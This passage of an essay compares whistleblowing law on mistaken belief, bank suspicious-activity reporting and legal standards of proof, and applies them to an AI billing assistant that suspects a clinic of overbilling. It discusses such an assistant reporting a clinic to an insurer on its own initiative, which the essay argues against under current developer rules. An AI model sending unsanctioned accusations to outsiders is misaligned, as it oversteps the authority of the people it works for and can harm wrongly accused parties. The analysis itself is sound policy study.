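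The words "tends to show" make the test even easier to meet. Thompsons Solicitors' *tending to show* describes a case brought by a Dr Soh, in which the appeal tribunal ruled that a worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a breach, but need not believe that the breach happened. Suppose the billing assistant estimated a 10% chance of overbilling before it saw the calendar and a 30% chance afterwards. It could honestly say that the calendar tends to show overbilling, even though it still judges overbilling unlikely.

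Predictions are different, because the statute covers future breaches only if they are "likely". The appeal tribunal in *Kraus* took this to mean more probable than not. Mr Kraus had warned only that a breach might happen, depending on later events, so he would have lost on this ground anyway. The Court of Appeal accepted that result but rejected the tribunal's reasoning about mistakes of law.

*Darnton v University of Surrey*, a 2002 decision that the Court of Appeal quoted, points out that if a worker says he saw something that did not happen, a tribunal will have good reason to doubt that he believed it. The factual standard is higher when a worker reports to outsiders, such as a regulator. *Darnton* notes that he must then usually believe that the information is substantially true, which the basic definition of a protected report does not require.

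### A label without facts

British judges have been much less willing to protect reports that contain only a legal conclusion. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that telling a hospital "the wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" would give information, but telling it "you are not complying with health and safety requirements" would only make an allegation. The statute protects disclosures of information.

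*Whistling to no avail; Protected disclosures post Kilraine v Wandsworth LBC* (2018) criticises the distinction between allegations and information because people often raise an alarm before they feel safe giving details. A nurse might tell managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk, and keep the rest for a confidential meeting. The article argues that even this conveys that the nurse holds the belief and takes it seriously. In *Kilraine* (2018), the Court of Appeal accepted that an allegation can contain information, but required "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show wrongdoing.

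A report can meet that requirement without naming an offence. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dobbie v Felton (t/a Feltons Solicitors)* (2021), which resembles the clinic case, a consultant at a law firm had emailed his supervisor about invoices to a major client. He wrote that they charged for many more hours of team time than a judge assessing the costs was likely to allow, and he identified whose work the files actually showed. The passage quoted in the judgment mentions no rule that the firm had broken. The original tribunal nevertheless found that he reasonably believed the information tended to show a breach of the firm's duties to its client, because he ran the case and would have known if others had worked on it. No tribunal found that the firm had in fact overcharged. (He appealed successfully on other points.)

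A probability estimate can also count as information. *Whistling to no avail* describes a salesman at Western Union who told an internal investigation that the company had about a 30% chance of reaching a sales target unless it changed its approach. The tribunal counted this as information because he based it on experience and knowledge of what was happening. Readers should give an assistant's "80%" similar weight only if somebody has tested the assistant's calibration on comparable claims.

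### American and European versions

In the United States, the rule depends on the statute, but most federal statutes protect reasonable mistakes. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), an appeal court held that the test for federal employees is whether a disinterested observer, knowing what the employee knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a Labor Department review board decided that employees who report fraud against shareholders can have a reasonable belief that is wrong in fact or law. They do not have to establish every element of the fraud, so they can leave materiality, for instance, to the authorities.

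The legal mistake must still be reasonable. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee complained after her supervisor read out a sexually explicit remark from a job applicant's file and joked about it with a colleague. The Supreme Court held that no reasonable person could have believed that this single incident broke the federal law on sex discrimination. New York was stricter until 2022. Its courts required private employees to show an actual violation under the state's main whistleblower statute, so employees could lose protection even for a reasonable mistake of fact.

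The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) requires reporters to have had reasonable grounds to believe both that their information was true and that it fell within the directive's scope. Honest mistakes about either are forgivable, and scope is a question of law. The directive is less explicit about a reporter who accurately describes conduct in a covered field but mistakenly thinks it unlawful. However, it defines "breaches" to include acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. If the clinic's tariff were in a covered field, that definition might include a manager's decision to cut appointments to 45 minutes to exploit a drafting error, even though every claim was lawful.

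### Suspicion as a form to fill in

Regulators tell US banks that they need not confirm a crime took place before reporting suspicious activity, because that is law enforcement's job. A bank must file a report on transactions of $5,000 or more if, among other grounds, they make no sense for that customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. Staff describe who did what, when and where, and why it seemed odd.

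Suppose a shopkeeper deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. The cashier can see the deposits but not their purpose. The shopkeeper may be trying to avoid the report, or his insurance may cover only $10,000 in cash on the premises. A report of the three deposits is accurate in both cases, and an investigator can ask about the insurance.

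The form still involves some classification, because the bank tentatively chooses among boxes for types of activity, including structuring and several kinds of fraud. Staff have also learned what counts as odd from lists of warning signs written with particular crimes in mind.

The system has two drawbacks that matter for software. Banks file many reports because they fear a penalty for not reporting and have legal immunity for what they report. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, counted about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and most of them probably describe something innocent. Banks are also forbidden to tell customers about a report, so the shopkeeper has no chance to mention his insurance before somebody reads it. An insurer that receives descriptions from an assistant could avoid the second problem by asking the clinic for its explanation.

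### What an opinion about legality implies

If the assistant adds "in my view this is unlawful", the sentence conveys more than a view. The US Supreme Court considered the opposite claim in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued, arguing that the statement was false.

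Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere statement of belief is not a false statement of fact merely because the belief proves wrong. But investors reasonably expect such a statement to rest on some inquiry. If a company says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, it may mislead people even if it is sincere. The company need not mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers had approved the contracts, a junior colleague's disagreement would not usually make the statement misleading.

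The ruling concerns securities law, but its reasoning applies well to an accusation. A reader who sees "this billing is unlawful" will assume that the assistant has read the tariff, looked for guidance and found nothing important against that conclusion. If the assistant has seen only a calendar and a set of claims, the opinion misleads the reader even if the tariff turns out to exclude notes. The report should therefore state which version of the tariff and which rulings the opinion rests on, and what the assistant looked for but did not find.

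### How sure to be about the law

Courts have standards of proof for factual claims. A US prosecutor must prove the facts beyond reasonable doubt, and the claimant in most civil cases must show that they are more likely than not. Gary Lawson, a US law professor, thinks claims about the law need standards of proof too. In *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology*, he imagines a contract whose price depends on what the public takes a phrase to mean. A court would probably let a linguist testify about that meaning. He predicts that if the same phrase appeared in a statute, the judge would almost certainly refuse to hear the linguist, because judges do not think of the law as something that anyone has to prove.

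Lawson thinks this is a mistake. Anyone who makes a claim about the law has decided, perhaps without noticing, what counts as evidence for it, how much weight each piece deserves, and how much is enough. Theories of interpretation cover the first two, but courts rarely state how much is enough. A few US jurisdictions require prosecutors to establish their reading of a criminal statute beyond reasonable doubt. Courts also ask for proof of foreign law, using expert witnesses and the same standards as for facts, and Lawson says this has caused no serious trouble.

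Enrique Schaerer, a practising lawyer, suggests that courts accept a reading of a statute if it is more likely than not to be correct, but require clear and convincing evidence for a reading of the constitution, because voters find it harder to correct a judge's mistake about the constitution. He intends these standards as rules of thumb.

Lawson's claim that statements about the law reduce to claims of fact on almost any theory of legal meaning is open to doubt. He extends it even to the theory that a statute means whatever the right moral theory says it should mean. Expressivists would deny that moral claims are claims of fact, and Hart would say that in the penumbra, where a rule doesn't settle the case, there is nothing yet to prove. But a standard of proof is useful on their views too, if it comes with a burden of proof. Suppose the assistant gives 40% to "the tariff excludes notes"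 and 60% to "notes count". If either side needs clear and convincing support, neither reading passes, and the result depends on who had to prove their case. When the assistant is the accuser, the burden should normally fall on it.

### One threshold or two

A developer could tell the assistant to report whenever the combined probability of wrongdoing, calculated by the formula in the previous section, reaches a fixed threshold. Alternatively, the developer could set separate thresholds for the law and the facts. The assistant would then list every description of events under which the billing is likely enough to be unlawful, add up the probabilities of those descriptions, and report if the total is high enough.

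The previous section described three clinics with a combined probability of 0.5. The last two columns of this table give the sums for strict and lenient legal thresholds.

| Clinic | Combined probability | Sum if the law must be at least 70% likely to forbid the billing | Sum if 40% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original clinic | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Notes proven, tariff evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
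| Tariff excludes notes, times evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the assistant treats the three clinics alike. With a factual threshold of 0.7 and the strict legal threshold, it makes no reports. With the same factual threshold and the lenient legal one, it reports on the first two clinics and looks for better records on the third.

A clinic wrongly accused of fraud suffers in much the same way whether the assistant misread the calendar or the tariff, so there is a reasonable case for a single threshold based on the total chance of error. Separate thresholds can also let weak accusations through. If an accusation of fraud has four independent elements and the assistant is 70% sure of each, every element meets a 70% threshold, but the chance that all four hold is only 24%. Scholars of evidence have long worried about the same problem in jury instructions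 that set a standard of proof for each element.

The argument leaves out who can correct the mistake. If the report sets out the facts, the insurer can check the assistant's reading of the tariff in a few minutes, but it would have to send an inspector to discover that 45 minutes were invented. This is a good reason to set a high factual threshold and a low legal one, provided that the report describes the conduct and states that the law is unclear. If the assistant sends only the word "fraud", the insurer can check neither the facts nor the legal classification, so both thresholds should be high. It is still worth checking the combined probability before sending any message that names an offence.

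### What carries over to an AI system

The leniency in *Babula* has several purposes, and not all of them apply equally to software. One is to encourage people to report wrongdoing when they are afraid of losing their jobs. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting employees, contractors, board members, outside evaluators and close relatives of people who report dangers at AI companies. Its list does not include AI systems, and the remedies it describes, such as back pay and temporary immigration status, would be useless to them. Fear of retaliation also discourages people from making careless accusations, whereas an assistant can send a thousand accusations with almost no risk to itself.

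The reasonable-belief standard is also meant to avoid demanding legal knowledge from people who cannot be expected to have it. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that somebody with similar expertise would hold in equivalent circumstances, and British tribunals also consider the reporter's own position. A language model that can search the tariff, the insurer's guidance and published rulings within seconds should meet a higher standard on the law than a receptionist. It may deserve more allowance on the facts, since it cannot go and see whether the clinician is still with the patient. Tribunals do roughly the opposite for a human eyewitness, allowing more for mistakes about the law than for mistakes about the facts.

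The purpose that carries over best is to get information to someone who can investigate it, which does not depend on who noticed the problem. This purpose also supports Ganz and Koch's recommendation to protect reports of dangers to public health and safety. They point out that often no law covers new AI risks, so there is no violation to report. Calling something a danger requires some judgment, but a reporter can describe a danger without knowing any statute.

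A harder problem arises when the same legal doubt applies to many cases. Suppose the assistant works for 1,000 clinics, all of which provably write notes in the last quarter of an hour, and it is 60% sure that the tariff excludes note-writing. If it reports every clinic, there is a 40% chance that all 1,000 reports are wrong. If its doubts were instead about the facts and independent from clinic to clinic, about 400 reports would be wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but a single question to the insurer would settle the legal doubt for every clinic. A threshold applied to one clinic at a time gives the assistant no reason to ask that question.

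A thousand human billing clerks would probably read the tariff in different ways, and their disagreement would show the insurer that the tariff was unclear. Copies of one model may all misread it in the same way, so the insurer should group their reports by the reading of the law they depend on and check each reading once before acting on any report in that group.

### What developers tell their models

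Developers currently restrict outside reporting more tightly than any of these tests would. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. But for now Anthropic tells Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because it thinks that the model's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for such reports. Anthropic acknowledges that this rule may sometimes fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

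Claude may still raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for authorisation or refuse to take part. It may also use a designated reporting channel if someone with the authority to allow this has explicitly done so. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, took a similar position. Their list of goals that a model must not adopt for itself included enforcing laws or morality, with whistleblowing as an example.

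Anthropic's concern about judgment covers errors of fact and errors of law without separating them. The tests of AI reporting described at the start partly support this caution, since instructions and workload changed how often models reported. But measuring calibration separately for facts and for law could justify different permissions. A model that was reliable about times and payments but poor at interpreting tariffs might safely send an insurer's auditors a list of discrepancies, through an approved channel, long before anyone should let it accuse a clinic of fraud.

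Under either company's rules, the billing assistant should not email the insurer on its own initiative. It can still tell the manager or the clinic's compliance officer what it has noticed. It needs to word that message well, because the compliance officer may forward it.

### A report without a label

For one appointment, the message might read as follows.

> The calendar shows a 45-minute appointment at 10:00 on 3 March, and the clinic billed the 60-minute item. The available records do not show when the clinician left the patient or whether she wrote notes afterwards. There is an estimated 80% chance that she spent less than an hour with the patient. The tariff does not specify whether time spent writing notes counts, and a search of the insurer's guidance found nothing about this. If it does count and she wrote notes until 11:00, the claim is correct.

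The compliance officer can check each sentence, and none contains an accusation. The message also leaves out the assistant's 40% estimate about the tariff. That estimate would help a reader who has no lawyer, but only if the assistant explained whether it was predicting a ruling or judging what the tariff already means, and only if someone had tested the assistant on other questions of interpretation.

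Even without the label, the message is not neutral, because the assistant chose these facts while looking for overbilling. The message can mislead by omission, as Omnicare's opinion could, for instance if it leaves out that the insurer's helpline had told the manager that notes count.

An unstated accusation is also harder to answer. A manager who reads "this may breach the tariff's rule on session length" knows to produce the time stamps and the record of her call to the helpline. If she receives only a table of appointments, she may not realise that anyone doubts her. Some readers will not notice the possible breach at all, which is presumably why banks have to explain what made a transaction suspicious as well as describe it.

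The assistant should explain why it selected the appointments it reports: "I selected these appointments because the billed time is longer than the scheduled time, which matters if the tariff excludes time spent on notes." It should also say how many appointments it examined, how many showed no mismatch, and which records it did not open. The compliance officer can then look for facts that a search for overbilling would have missed.
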